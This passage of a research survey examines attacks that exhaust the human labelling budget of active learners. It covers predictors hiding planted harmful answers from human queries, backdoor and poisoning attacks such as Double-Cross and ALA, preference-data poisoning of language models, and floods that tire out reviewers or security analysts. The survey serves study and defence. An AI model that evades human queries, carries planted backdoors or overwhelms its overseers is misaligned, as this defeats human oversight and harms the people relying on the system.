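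The algorithm is essentially the same as before. The proof treats straying from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the total chance of straying over T rounds is at most R, the agent loses at most about T × R in reward. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, R is about 3% for one feature and a million rounds, and the agent makes about 32,000 queries. With ten features, it makes about 534,000.

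Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, which remains a major open problem. Their adversary sets the rules of the environment before the first round. An attacker who watches for queries and sends new inputs in response doesn't fit this model unless those inputs depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

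Some experimental evidence supports asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun, a video game environment in which trained agents often pursue the wrong goal once conditions change, and found that it consistently improved performance. The experiment did not include an attacker trying to use up the mentor's time.

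### An adversary inside the predictor

Researchers in AI alignment had already discussed the harm a single mistake can do. Taylor (2016) argued that the usual guarantees are too weak when one bad prediction can be catastrophic and new data may not resemble the training data. A predictor should therefore either answer reliably or flag that it can't. The paper listed this problem first among eight research topics, under the name "inductive ambiguity identification".

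In the 2015 essay *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, Paul Christiano asked which one of 100,000 daily questions a human should answer while a predictor imitates the human on the rest. He measured the predictor's errors in bits, where falling one bit behind a good predictor means giving the human's actual answer half the probability that the good one does. The predictor may fall at most ten bits behind in total, and on every bad day it falls at least one bit behind on average.

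If the human answers a random question each day, the answer reveals on average only a 100,000th of the day's gap, so correcting the predictor could take a million bad days, or more than 2,700 years. If the system can inspect the predictor's hypotheses and at least a thousandth of them by weight are good, asking the question they disagree on most each day limits the bad days to at most 1,000. Christiano doubted that any strategy could do better in the worst case, where about a thousand equally likely models each make one odd prediction. The essay left open what to do when the system can't inspect the hypotheses.

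Christiano wanted a solution that works even if the errors are adversarial. Suppose the predictor gives half its weight to a correct model and half to a model with harmful answers planted on a few important inputs. A human label on any of those inputs would expose the bad model, so the planted answers can do damage only on inputs that no human labels. An adversary inside the predictor therefore benefits from avoiding queries, while an outside attacker trying to exhaust the labelling budget benefits from causing them, as long as they are about something other than the target.

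Researchers disagree about how serious the inside threat is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute several arguments that a system trained to imitate humans could cause extinction, including one by Christiano. An outsider could exhaust the labelling budget whether or not those arguments are correct.

An inside adversary may sometimes want a query too. In *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, Taylor notes that a malicious predictor might deliberately disagree about a "weird" question that causes harm when put to a human. Taylor's system therefore takes questions as they arrive instead of searching for disputed ones, so a malicious predictor has to wait for a question it can exploit.

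This protection doesn't apply to an outside attacker, who can write questions. The two threats can also reinforce each other. An outsider might supply the question that triggers a malicious predictor, or use up the day's one human answer so that nobody checks the planted questions.

Christiano's rule for hypotheses that the system can inspect resists this attack better. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them correct, and each gives a definite answer to every question. An outsider could choose which questions the human answers by submitting the most disputed one every day. But by the |H| − 1 bound for finite classes, only the correct hypothesis would remain after at most 999 answers. The outsider can therefore only delay learning, though the attack can still succeed if the target arrives during the delay.

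When human answers vary, the learner can ask for help only if its models assign different probabilities to those answers. Cohen's imitator, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the human with the remaining probability. Suppose one plausible model assigns a 90% probability to the human approving a payment and another assigns 60%. The imitator can approve with probability 60%, reject with probability 10% and ask the human with probability 30%.

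This rule resists one of the easiest flooding attacks. If every model predicts that people would split evenly on a message, the probabilities add up to 100% and the imitator doesn't query, however many copies arrive. An attacker has to find inputs on which the models still disagree, and Cohen proves that queries rapidly become less frequent. The drawback is that the imitator decides evenly split cases at random, as a human might.

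The safety result limits how much more likely a dangerous event becomes when the imitator acts in the human's place, but it assumes that the human answers every query. If an attacker has already used up the human's time, the imitator in the payment example still has a 30% chance of needing an answer, and the theorem doesn't cover what it does without one.

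## Experiments on small classifiers

By 2012 researchers were testing attacks on active learners in experiments with simple classifiers. These early experiments showed how easily an attacker can get a learner to query chosen inputs, but none of them tried to keep one target input unlabelled.

Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, attacked a learner that used naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier common in spam filters. They proposed an adding attack and a deleting attack. Judging by their names, the first adds inputs to the collection the learner chooses from and the second removes some. Both lowered the learner's sampling efficiency, which usually means the accuracy gained per label. A less efficient learner needs more labels to reach the same accuracy and may use up its budget first. Only the adding attack resembles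 budget exhaustion, since an attacker who can delete inputs could delete the target itself.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) write that poisoning an active learner aims to raise both its error rate and the cost of labelling.

In 2014 Brad Miller and colleagues published *Adversarial Active Learning* as an open-problem paper, meant mainly to pose questions for other researchers. They argued that active learning worsens some existing vulnerabilities and presented SALT, a software testbed for experiments on active learners under attack.

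The best-known attack from that paper is on a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest labelled examples of both classes. According to *Adversarial Learning*, a 2017 review by David Miller, Hu and colleagues, the attacker added inputs near the current boundary, where uncertainty sampling would pick them, and chose each one to reduce accuracy as much as possible once it was labelled. This demonstration used only two features.

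### One injected input per query

David Miller and colleagues then ran their own experiments, also on a linear support vector machine. Each experiment started with 210 inputs, 105 from each of two classes. The learner got labels for five inputs per class to train on and another five per class to calibrate its probabilities, which left 190 unlabelled. It queried one input at a time and retrained after every label.

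The attacker knew the labelled examples, the unlabelled pool and the learner's current boundary. Before each query, the attacker added one input to the pool, chosen as follows:

1. Move a copy of every training example and every unlabelled input straight to the nearest point on the current boundary.
2. For each of these copies, estimate how accurate the classifier would be after retraining on it.
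3. Inject the copy with the lowest estimate.

If the boundary is *w*·*x* + *b* = 0, the first step replaces *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x* + *b*)*w*/|*w*|². For example, if the boundary in the plane is the vertical line *x*₁ = 0.3, the point (2, 1) moves to (0.3, 1), where the learner's uncertainty is highest. The attacker has 200 such points to choose from in the first round.

The second step estimates the expected utility, which is the share of all inputs that the retrained classifier should get right, averaged over the two labels the new input might receive. When an input's true label is unknown, the calculation uses the current classifier's probabilities. For example, if the current classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a 5 and the retrained one gives it 80%, the image contributes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The attacker must retrain the classifier twice for each copy, or about 400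 times per injected input, which is quick for a classifier this small.

### A short delay in two dimensions

The first experiment used two classes of points in the plane, one clustered around (2, 0) and the other around (−2, 0). The best boundary was the vertical line halfway between them, which still leaves about 2.3% of points on the wrong side. A program acted as the annotator and labelled each point according to its side of the line.

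Under uncertainty sampling, the learner queried the attacker's point in every round. In a single trial, its boundary had tilted away from the vertical after nine queries, although every label agreed with the best rule. A support vector machine is trained to keep its boundary away from all labelled examples, so a new example on the boundary shifts it, and it can shift too far when few other labels constrain it.

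The researchers then averaged ten trials, which used the same 210 points but different starting labels, and measured errors on 400 other points. The attack raised the error rate for the first 15 queries but did no lasting damage after that. Once the learner's boundary was close to the best one, correct labels for points on the learner's boundary could help refine it. As in the threshold examples, inputs uncertain enough for the learner to query can also be informative.

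David Miller and colleagues conclude that in two dimensions the attack only delays learning. The delay matters more when the labelling budget is small. A learner with 100 labels still has 85 left after the first 15, but one with ten labels runs out while the attack is still doing harm.

### A longer delay on handwritten digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell fives from sixes. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 features. The researchers again ran ten trials, with the same numbers of starting labels and unlabelled images as before. The test set had 456 fives and 462 sixes.

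The learner again queried the attacker's input every time it used uncertainty sampling. The attack turned uncertainty sampling from the best query rule tested into the worst, and learning took much longer to recover than it had in the plane.

The number of features probably explains much of the difference. A line in the plane has only an angle and a position, and a few labels near it are enough to estimate both. With 784 features, the boundary can be wrong in hundreds of directions, and a label that corrects one of them may do little to correct the rest. This helps an attacker who wants labels to be uninformative, and most real text and image classifiers also have many features.

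### How close this comes to exhaustion

The captured share was 100% in both experiments, with one injected input per query. An attacker could therefore have used up a budget of B labels with B inputs, the same number as in the simplest counting argument. Zhi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that uncertainty-based query rules were still the most widely used, so the result is relevant beyond old classifiers.

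But this attacker was unusually well informed, because it knew the classifier's exact boundary before every query. *Adversarial Learning* criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows the classifier, which it considers reasonable only for an insider or a publicly available classifier. Yet the only assumption it drops is that the attacker also knows the true distribution of inputs and labels.

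Exact knowledge of the boundary matters because the learner queries an injected input only if it is closer to the boundary than every ordinary one. In two dimensions, with 190 ordinary points in the pool, the nearest ordinary point is on average about 0.05 from the best boundary. If the attacker's estimate of the boundary were off by 0.2, the learner would usually query an ordinary point instead. Injecting several points at slightly different positions would fix this, but the attack would then need several inputs per query.

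The experiments also had no target. Every query went to an injected input, so all 190 ordinary inputs stayed unlabelled while the attack ran, and any of them could have been the target. But an attacker also needs the learner to misclassify the target, and the experiments measured only the error rate on the whole test set. One extra mistake among 918 digits raises that rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so a budget-exhaustion attack could succeed completely with little change in test error. The learner could also classify a particular target correctly even if test error rose sharply.

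### Wrong labels and refused labels

David Miller and colleagues also objected that the 2014 attack depended on mistakes by the annotator. As they read the earlier paper, its annotator followed neither the best possible rule nor the true probabilities of the two classes, and so could give an attacker's input the wrong label. They concede that the paper is not very clear about this. They consider frequent mislabelling unrealistic.

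The 2017 experiments show that an attack of this kind can do harm without any wrong labels. They don't show whether the 2014 attack could have done so, because the 2017 attacker chose its inputs by a different method. Wrong labels might well have made the damage last, as the researchers expected for the points in the plane.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), two of whom were among the 2017 paper's four authors, soften its criticism of the 2014 attack in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. They still say the attack needs somewhat noisy labels, but accept that this is a reasonable assumption if the annotator is unreliable or an insider.

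The dispute matters less for budget exhaustion, which works even when the labels are correct. A wrong label would help the attacker further only if it happened to mislead the learner about the target.

Correct labels are also harder to define for the digits than for points in the plane. Some of the injected images looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. The annotator, another support vector machine trained on the full data set, always assigned a label. Of four such images shown in the paper, it labelled three as 6 and one as 5.

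An annotator might refuse to label these images. *Adversarial Learning* counts refusal as a defence, and it does protect the classifier from a misleading example. But it doesn't protect a labelling budget measured in the annotator's time, because the annotator has already looked at the image. The learner has also used a query without learning anything, which suits the attacker even better than a correct label. If the system leaves the refused image in the pool, the learner may query it again.

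Filtering out strange images before anyone looks at them would save annotators' time. David Miller and colleagues suggest that a fairly simple anomaly detector could stop the 2014 attack, but they did not test one. Their later review describes other poisoning work in which attackers placed their inputs close together so that none looked like an outlier. Attackers might get many borderline inputs past a filter in the same way, unless the filter also removes near-duplicates.

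### Mixing query rules

David Miller and colleagues tested a defence that makes the query rule partly random. For each query, the learner uses a second rule with probability *p* and uncertainty sampling otherwise. The second rule can be random selection, or it can pick the input with the highest expected utility, the measure that the attacker minimises. They kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at discovering classes that nobody has labelled yet.

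The results they describe for mixtures use expected utility, with *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. Random selection appears on its own as a baseline.

| Query rule | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling only | Short delay in the plane, much longer delay on digits | Best rule on digits |
| Mixture with 25–75% expected utility | Lower error as the share of expected utility rises | Little difference between the shares |
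| Expected utility only | Fastest improvement at first, but a worse boundary in the long run | Also a worse boundary in the long run |
| Random selection only | Does well on digits, but ends less accurate than the mixtures in the plane | Does poorly on digits |

On the digits under attack, the mixture with 75% expected utility reduced the error quickly and steadily. Expected utility alone picked many inputs from one class and neglected the other. Mixing in uncertainty sampling reduced this imbalance.

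So a rule that mixes uncertainty sampling with expected utility can protect accuracy with little downside, at least in two small tasks. If uncertainty sampling makes a quarter of the queries and expected utility never picks an injected input, the share of labels that goes to injected inputs falls from 100% to about 25%, leaving about 30 of 40 labels for ordinary inputs.

These 30 labels go to the inputs with the highest expected utility. A particular target may not be among them, so the labels don't necessarily help with it. An attacker who can choose the target might pick one from the class that the rule neglects.

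The test was also easier than it would be against someone trying to exhaust the budget. The attacker in the test injected the inputs with the lowest expected utility, which the second rule avoids. An attacker who only wants to use up labels could add two inputs before each query, one on the boundary and one with high expected utility. Both parts of the mixture would then tend to pick injected inputs. The high-utility inputs would probably make the classifier more accurate overall, but this would not hinder the attacker unless those inputs also settled the target's label. The experiments did not include an attacker who adapted to the mixture.

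Expected utility also takes a lot of computation. With 190 unlabelled inputs and two possible labels, the learner has to retrain 380 times to choose one query. A spam filter with 20,000 messages would have to retrain 40,000 times, so a large system would need a shortcut or a second rule that takes less computation.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis describe four criteria that an operator might want to combine anyway: picking the most uncertain input, the most unusual one, a random one, or the one most likely to belong to a category that calls for action. They say that switching randomly between several criteria makes the learner select an attacker's inputs less often. This is true if the attacker sends only borderline inputs, but someone attacking a spam filter could send a borderline message, a bizarre one and a blatant piece of spam before each query. If the four criteria are equally likely to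 be used, the attacker's messages could account for about 75% of the queries.

The attacker can't design an input that random selection is more likely to pick, so randomly chosen queries are the hardest for the attacker to use up. If the digit learner chose 20 of its 40 queries at random, the target would have about a 10% chance of being labelled, but an attacker could cut that to about 1% by adding 1,900 images to the pool.

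## Experiments on deep networks

In David Miller and colleagues' experiments on support vector machines, the attacker knew the learner's boundary exactly. Researchers have since attacked deep networks, which classify images or sounds through many layers of calculation. In some of these experiments, the attacker knew far less about the learner. None of these researchers aimed to exhaust a labelling budget, but in one study the learner spent nearly all its labels on injected inputs.

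### Different pictures, matching features

The early layers of a deep network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layers turn the features into a label. Training every layer takes many labelled images. A developer who can afford only a few hundred labels often takes a network that someone else trained on another task, freezes most of it, and trains only new last layers. Müller and Böttinger attacked active learners built this way.

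The attacker changed ordinary images so slightly that people would hardly notice, yet the frozen layers gave all of them nearly the same features. The attacker picked features that clean images almost never produce, so the learner's predictions on the injected images are uncertain from the start. They stay uncertain after some of the images are labelled, because an annotator correctly labels one a bird and another a horse, which attaches different labels to nearly identical features. The learner therefore keeps querying the other injected images.

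These images have an effect similar to that of a message that divides the staff evenly, although people find the images clear. The attacker has to know which public network the developer froze, but doesn't need to know the new layers or the query rule.

Each learner started with 20 labelled inputs and made 500 queries. It used entropy sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling that picks the inputs for which the network divides its probability most evenly among the classes. The data were small photographs from the STL10 and CIFAR-10 collections and recordings of ten spoken words from AudioSet. The attacker added 500 inputs to the pool, the same as the number of queries, so the share of injected inputs that the learner picked is also the captured share.

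| Data | Trainable layers | Captured share | Captured share if querying at random | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL10 | 2 | 86.0% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| AudioSet | 1 | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| AudioSet | 2 | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

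With one trainable layer, the learner didn't label any clean inputs after its first 20. The attack also required little computation. Preparing one input took one to two minutes on an ordinary processor, so all 500 took between 10 and 16 hours.

### Lost labels or misleading labels

Accuracy could have fallen for two reasons. The learner lost up to 500 labels it would otherwise have spent on clean inputs, and it trained on hundreds of inputs with matching features and conflicting labels. Müller and Böttinger blame the conflicting labels. But a learner with only its 20 starting labels, about two per class, would probably do badly too, and they don't report its accuracy before the first query.

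The experiments give weak evidence that the lost labels reduced accuracy. On STL10, the learner with two trainable layers spent 70 of its 500 labels on clean images and reached 70% accuracy, twice that of the learner that spent none on them. But the second trainable layer may also have helped it cope with conflicting labels. Training the same learners on only the 20 starting labels would have shown how much of the damage came from exhausting the labelling budget.

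An operator who discovers the attack can delete the injected inputs and retrain, which removes the conflicting labels. The 500 labels are still gone.

When the captured share is 100%, any clean input in the pool could have been the target. In the first row of the table, accuracy fell by 51.5 percentage points, so at least 51.5% of the test images went from a correct prediction to a wrong one. The attack would therefore have worked at least half the time on a target picked at random from similar images. This estimate is rough because the inputs a learner would query are usually harder than average.

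### What a backdoor attacker needs from a label

Müller and Böttinger mainly wanted to reduce the classifier's accuracy. Backdoor attackers, who want a hidden pattern to trigger a particular mistake, depend even more on how the learner uses its labels.

In the Double-Cross attack of 2021, the attacker adds a faint pattern to ordinary pictures of one class. The pattern makes the network unsure, so the learner queries the pictures, and annotators label them correctly. After retraining, the network associates the pattern with that class, and the attacker can add a stronger version to other pictures so that the network misclassifies them. For example, someone could submit harmless adverts with the pattern to a platform that screens adverts, and later add the pattern to racist ones.

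The main test used a network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The learner used margin sampling and queried every image whose two highest class probabilities differed by less than 0.3. Images marked with the attacker's pattern made up less than 0.1% of the training data, 778 in one case. After training, the network assigned over 90% of test images with the pattern to the attacker's class and was as accurate as before on clean images. An attacker who saw only the network's predicted labels succeeded on average 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

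The researchers also tested the attack on human annotators in June 2020, using their own model on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform that passes labelling jobs to paid online workers. Every marked image met the platform's default condition for requesting a label. Three workers then labelled each of 1,000 images, 210 of which were marked. The marked images got the label the attacker wanted 98.1% of the time, and the clean ones got the correct label 99.1% of the time.

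The commercial platform's default rule selected all the marked images, which is more relevant to budget exhaustion than the workers' answers, because labels use up the budget whether or not they are correct. The researchers chose the mix of marked and clean images, so the test doesn't measure what share of the budget an attack would capture. The workers returned all 3,000 labels in less than an hour, which suggests that an operator attacked on such a platform would run out of money long before the workers ran out of time.

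The main Double-Cross experiments set no limit on the learner's labelling budget. The learner queried every image below the threshold, so injecting more images would have raised the labelling cost without keeping any target from the annotators.

A backdoor attacker may want images that are uncertain enough to be queried but clear enough to teach the network the backdoor pattern, whereas a budget-exhaustion attacker needs only the uncertainty. In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, Mendez (2025) tested three types of network on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The learner queried the images that the network classified with the least certainty, and in most tests the attacker altered some of these images after the learner selected them. The backdoor worked best in the queried images with the most certain classifications.

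Most of these tests can't show whether an attacker can attract queries, because the attacker altered images only after the learner had chosen them. In one experiment, Mendez also tried altering 1% or 5% of the pool beforehand, and the backdoor worked less reliably. With one type of pattern on handwritten digits, success fluctuated between about 60% and 100%, compared with nearly 100% when the attacker altered images already chosen. The attacker hadn't designed the images to look uncertain, and the learner probably skipped many of them. The learner also queried 22,500 of the 47,400 digits in the pool, so labels were hardly scarce.

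### Taking most of one round

An attacker with full access to the network can use up most of a round's queries with very few inputs. Zhi and colleagues tested their attack, ALA, on a learner that started with a trained network and a pool of distorted images. They had distorted the images, for example with blur or noise, until the network misclassified them. The learner labelled 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds, so the labelling budget B was 10% of the pool. The attacker put a trigger pattern on 0.5% or 1% of the images and searched for further small changes that made the network less certain about them.

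Zhi and colleagues report the share of injected images that the learner picked. If the attacker controls 1% of the pool, there are as many injected images as queries in one round, so the share picked in the first round is also that round's captured share. The table shows this first-round share and the backdoor's final success rate for the more effective of two trigger patterns. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the least-confidence rule picks the images whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

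| Query rule | First-round captured share: CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | Backdoor success: CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 22% | 84% |
| Entropy | 73% | 79% | 86% | 48% | 34% | 94% |
| Margin | 25% | 10% | 21% | 38% | 27% | 91% |
| Least confidence | 82% | 76% | 88% | 52% | 35% | 94% |

The highest success rates, around 94%, were on SVHN, where the backdoor also succeeded 84% of the time with random selection. Uncertainty sampling made a much bigger difference on CIFAR-10, where the least-confidence rule raised the success rate from 20% to 52%.

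The attacker could capture at most 10% of the labels over all ten rounds, because it supplied only one input for every ten labels. But if each round were a day with its own budget, the attacker would have taken up to 88% of the first day's labels. With 10,000 images and 100 labels a day, the least-confidence rule on CIFAR-10 would have left only 18 labels for clean images on the first day. A target ranked 50th among the clean images would not have been labelled that day, though it could have been selected on one of the nine remaining days.

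The backdoor can fail even when the attack uses up labels. With the other trigger pattern on SVHN, 62% of the first round's queries under the entropy rule went to injected images, which would still have helped an attacker trying to exhaust the budget. But the network assigned only about 10% of marked test images to the attacker's class, no better than guessing among ten classes.

ALA's advantage disappeared after the first round. On CIFAR-10, the entropy rule picked 73.4% of the injected images in that round and had picked only 73.6% by the end. Random selection would have picked about 9% of the leftover images in the last nine rounds, but the learner picked less than 1%. Zhi and colleagues suggest that retraining after the first round made the network more certain about the leftover images. An attacker who faces a daily quota would therefore need new inputs every day.

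The attack was less effective against margin sampling, probably because the attacker had optimised the images for entropy. Suppose a network gives one class a probability of 28% and nine others 8% each for one image. The entropy is 2.2, close to the maximum of 2.3, but the gap between the top two classes is 20 percentage points. For a second image, the network splits its probability evenly between two classes, so the entropy is only 0.7 and the gap is zero. Entropy sampling would choose the first image, and margin sampling the second. An attacker who knew that the learner used margins could optimise for them, as the Double-Cross attacker did.

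ALA needed access to the network. When Zhi and colleagues tried their images on networks with a different design or different random starting weights, the learner picked them about as often as random selection would. Images that were highly uncertain under one network were often not uncertain under another. Müller and Böttinger's attack avoids this problem because the attacker and developer use the same frozen layers.

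The Double-Cross attacker had no copy of the network but could test patterns on it by submitting up to about 520,000 images. Most marked images still had no effect on training. For an attacker who saw only predicted labels, an average of 28 out of 5,000 images per class got into a round of training on CIFAR-10, and 283 out of about 7,300 on SVHN. If the researchers tried the pattern on every image of the class, as Mendez describes, the attacker needed about 180 inputs per label on CIFAR-10 and 26 on SVHN. A budget-exhaustion attacker might need fewer, because its inputs wouldn't all have to carry the same faint pattern.

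### Which defences carry over

Random querying worked well against ALA. It kept the captured share close to the attacker's 1% share of the pool, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. On clean images from the pool, random querying was about one percentage point more accurate than entropy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and about three points less accurate on Fashion-MNIST. Random querying was far worse in the spam-filtering experiments. The difference may be that the network had misclassified every image in ALA's pool, so almost any label could be informative. Random querying would still give a particular target only a 10% chance of getting a label over the ten rounds.

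Zhi and colleagues also suggest combining several query rules or switching between them at random, but do not test either. Mixing rules protected accuracy on the small classifiers in *Adversarial Learning*. To attack a deep network that mixes rules, an attacker would have to find inputs that score highly under more than one rule, and the margin results suggest that this takes at least some extra effort.

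Müller and Böttinger found that their attack had no effect when they also trained the frozen layers. But their image network has more than 25 million adjustable weights, and training them takes many more labels than the learner has at the start. An attacker can exhaust the labelling budget before the learner has enough labels to use this defence.

Double-Cross tested robust training, which teaches a network to give the same answer when someone alters an image slightly. On CIFAR-10, this cut the backdoor's success rate from more than 60% to 15.5% with a weaker pattern and 23.2% with a stronger one, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 90%. Robust training should also make it harder for an attacker to turn a clear image into an uncertain one, but these success rates don't show whether the learner queried fewer marked images. It wouldn't stop an attacker who sends images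 that are already hard to classify.

Filtering out unusual inputs is a problem for an active learner, because those are often the inputs it needs labelled. Mendez describes another group's query rule that accounts for how many similar inputs there are and improved robustness by up to 24.4% over earlier methods. Such a rule might do badly against Müller and Böttinger's attack, because its 500 inputs have nearly the same features and so form a dense group. A filter for near-duplicates could remove most of that group after the first few labels if it compared features rather than pixels, but Müller and Böttinger didn't test one.

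### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how often an attacker can exhaust an active learner's budget before a chosen target gets its label. Of the four conditions for success, the deep-network studies mainly test whether the learner queries the injected inputs, and Mendez tests this only indirectly. Müller and Böttinger's results also bear on the other conditions, because their learner used up its budget and then misclassified many test images. But their attack had no target, and they measured only overall accuracy. In the Double-Cross and ALA experiments, accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

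*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists an adversary's influence over labelling as a subject that still needs analysis. According to *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), all active learning schemes in the literature risk being poisoned, and defending them is an open problem.

*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) describes something very close to budget exhaustion. In the paper, a learner sends unusual commands to security analysts to catch intruders who misuse a computer's own software. An intruder could run many unusual commands before the attack, making the analysts less likely to investigate the malicious one. But the analysts would still look into the computer that produced the unusual commands and would probably find the intruder there. These commands can therefore expose a malicious command from the same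 source, even if their labels give the learner no information about it.

Research on language models in 2026 doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Developers train these models partly on people's choices between two answers, and attackers can poison this preference data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) includes tests on an image and text model with 8% of the training data poisoned, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) covers training on preferences already collected. Neither involves a learner that chooses which answers people compare next, so an attacker has no query budget to exhaust. The nearest equivalent is a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), in which harmless requests tire out a human reviewer before a malicious one arrives, but it doesn't involve an active learner.

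Malware detection would be a realistic setting for the missing experiment. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit at most 10,000 apps a day to Google Play and that an average company can review only 80 samples a day by hand. An experimenter could give a learner 10,000 apps and 80 labels a day. The targets could be several hundred apps that the learner normally queries but would misclassify without their labels.

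The experimenter would then repeat each run with the same clean apps and the same random choices, but with injected inputs added, and record whether the learner still queried each target and, if not, whether it misclassified that target. Varying the number of injected inputs would show how many the attack needs. With fixed scores, 51 would be enough to displace a target in 30th place, but the attack could need many more against a learner that retrains.

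Müller and Böttinger's experiment lacks a run that leaves out the injected inputs and instead reduces the budget by the number of labels they had used up. If the learner misclassified just as many targets in that run, the lost labels alone would explain the harm. If it misclassified fewer, training on the injected inputs must have caused some of the harm.

With 400 independent targets, the measured success rate would usually be within five percentage points of the true rate. But targets in the same run share one trained model, so their results aren't independent, and the experimenter would need many separate runs for that precision.

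## Floods against human reviewers in working systems

No public report appears to describe an attacker exhausting the labelling budget of a deployed active learner. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish their query rules or budgets, and staff may mistake an exhausted budget for a busy day. The nearest documented cases are floods against people who review security alerts or bug reports. None involved an active learner, but malware research shows how many labels an attacker would have to use up.

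### How many labels malware analysts can supply

Malware detectors go out of date as malware and ordinary software change. Researchers therefore test them on files collected over several years and let the detector select a limited number of files per day or month for an analyst to label. They usually simulate the analyst by looking up labels they already have.

*Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) tested a detector on 1.1 million programs spanning two and a half years. With false alarms on 0.5% of harmless programs, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviews and 89% with 80 reviews a day. An earlier version, *Back to the Future*, gives 77% for ten reviews a day.

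Budgets for Android apps are smaller. *ADAPT* (2025) used 50 labels a month, *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* used between 50 and 400, and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) used 400. The table compares three budgets with the average number of new programs. The size of the second collection comes from *CITADEL* (2025).

| Study | Labels a month | New programs a month | Share labelled |
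|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 2,400 | 36,700 | 6.5% |
| *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* | 200 | 3,840 | 5.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues | 400 | 4,700 | 8.5% |

Security companies receive far more files than these collections contain. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, by Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, reports that one company can collect over a million unique files a day, and that only a tiny amount of this data interests a human expert. Eighty reviews a day would cover 0.008% of a million files.

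An attacker could easily send enough files. A budget of 400 labels a month is about 13 a day, and 80 extra files in a million wouldn't stand out. It is harder to make the detector uncertain enough about those files to select them for labelling.

### Steering real apps towards or away from an analyst

Herzog and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the detector completely and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one. In one test, the attacker stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as harmless, and in another, the attacker kept going until the detector was also too confident to request a label. The second attack avoids the label requests that a flood tries to cause. An attacker with the same control could instead try to cause them by stopping where the detector is least certain.

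The first test also shows that labelling an attacker's inputs can help the learner. When the modified apps never entered training, the attack fooled DRMD, one of the detectors tested, on all the malware it had previously caught. When the modified apps were available for labelling, the attack succeeded only 26% of the time. DREBIN, an older detector, remained fully vulnerable even then. A flood of malware resembling the target could therefore backfire, so harmless apps that look suspicious would be safer for the attacker.

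Herzog and colleagues' own detector might be easy to flood with harmless apps that it scores as uncertain. Adding features to an app can never lower its malware score, which stopped every attack they tried. But an attacker could add suspicious features to a harmless app until its score rose into the uncertain range. Herzog and colleagues note that adding malicious features to harmless apps could help someone poison the detector, but they didn't test this.

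### What the lost labels are worth

If a sustained flood used up the labelling budget on samples that taught the detector nothing, the detector could do about as badly as one that never gets new labels. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, a detector trained only once missed 38% of malware on average over seven years. With 200 new labels a month, the best method missed 9%.

Training a detector on its own predictions is a poor substitute for the missing labels. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On Windows programs, a detector that was never retrained scored 66.3 out of 100, and retraining it on its own most confident predictions lowered the score to 61 or less.

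Their labelling budgets were percentages of each incoming batch, so a flood would also increase the budget, but this would do little to protect the learner. Their Android test data contained 13,750 apps per quarter on average, so a 10% budget gives 1,375 labels. Every ten extra inputs add only one label to that budget. An attacker whose inputs all rank highest would therefore need 1,528 of them to use up the budget, instead of the 1,375 needed if it were fixed, and the operator would have to pay for about 150 more labels.

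In these tests, random querying outscored entropy sampling by 76.7 to 68.3 on Windows programs with 1% labelled. A small random sample may have been more representative than a small batch of uncertain programs. With 10% labelled, entropy sampling was ahead by 90.4 to 86.5. On Android apps with 1% labelled, random querying did slightly worse than no retraining.

### Tools that flood security staff with alarms

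Attackers have had tools for flooding security staff with false alarms since at least 2001. Intrusion-detection systems watch network traffic and raise an alarm when it matches a signature, a pattern typical of a known attack. Stick, a program written by Giovanni, generates traffic that sets off these alarms. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* describes it as an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Organisations hire just enough people to handle the normal number of alarms, so a large number of false ones leaves nobody free to find the real attack.

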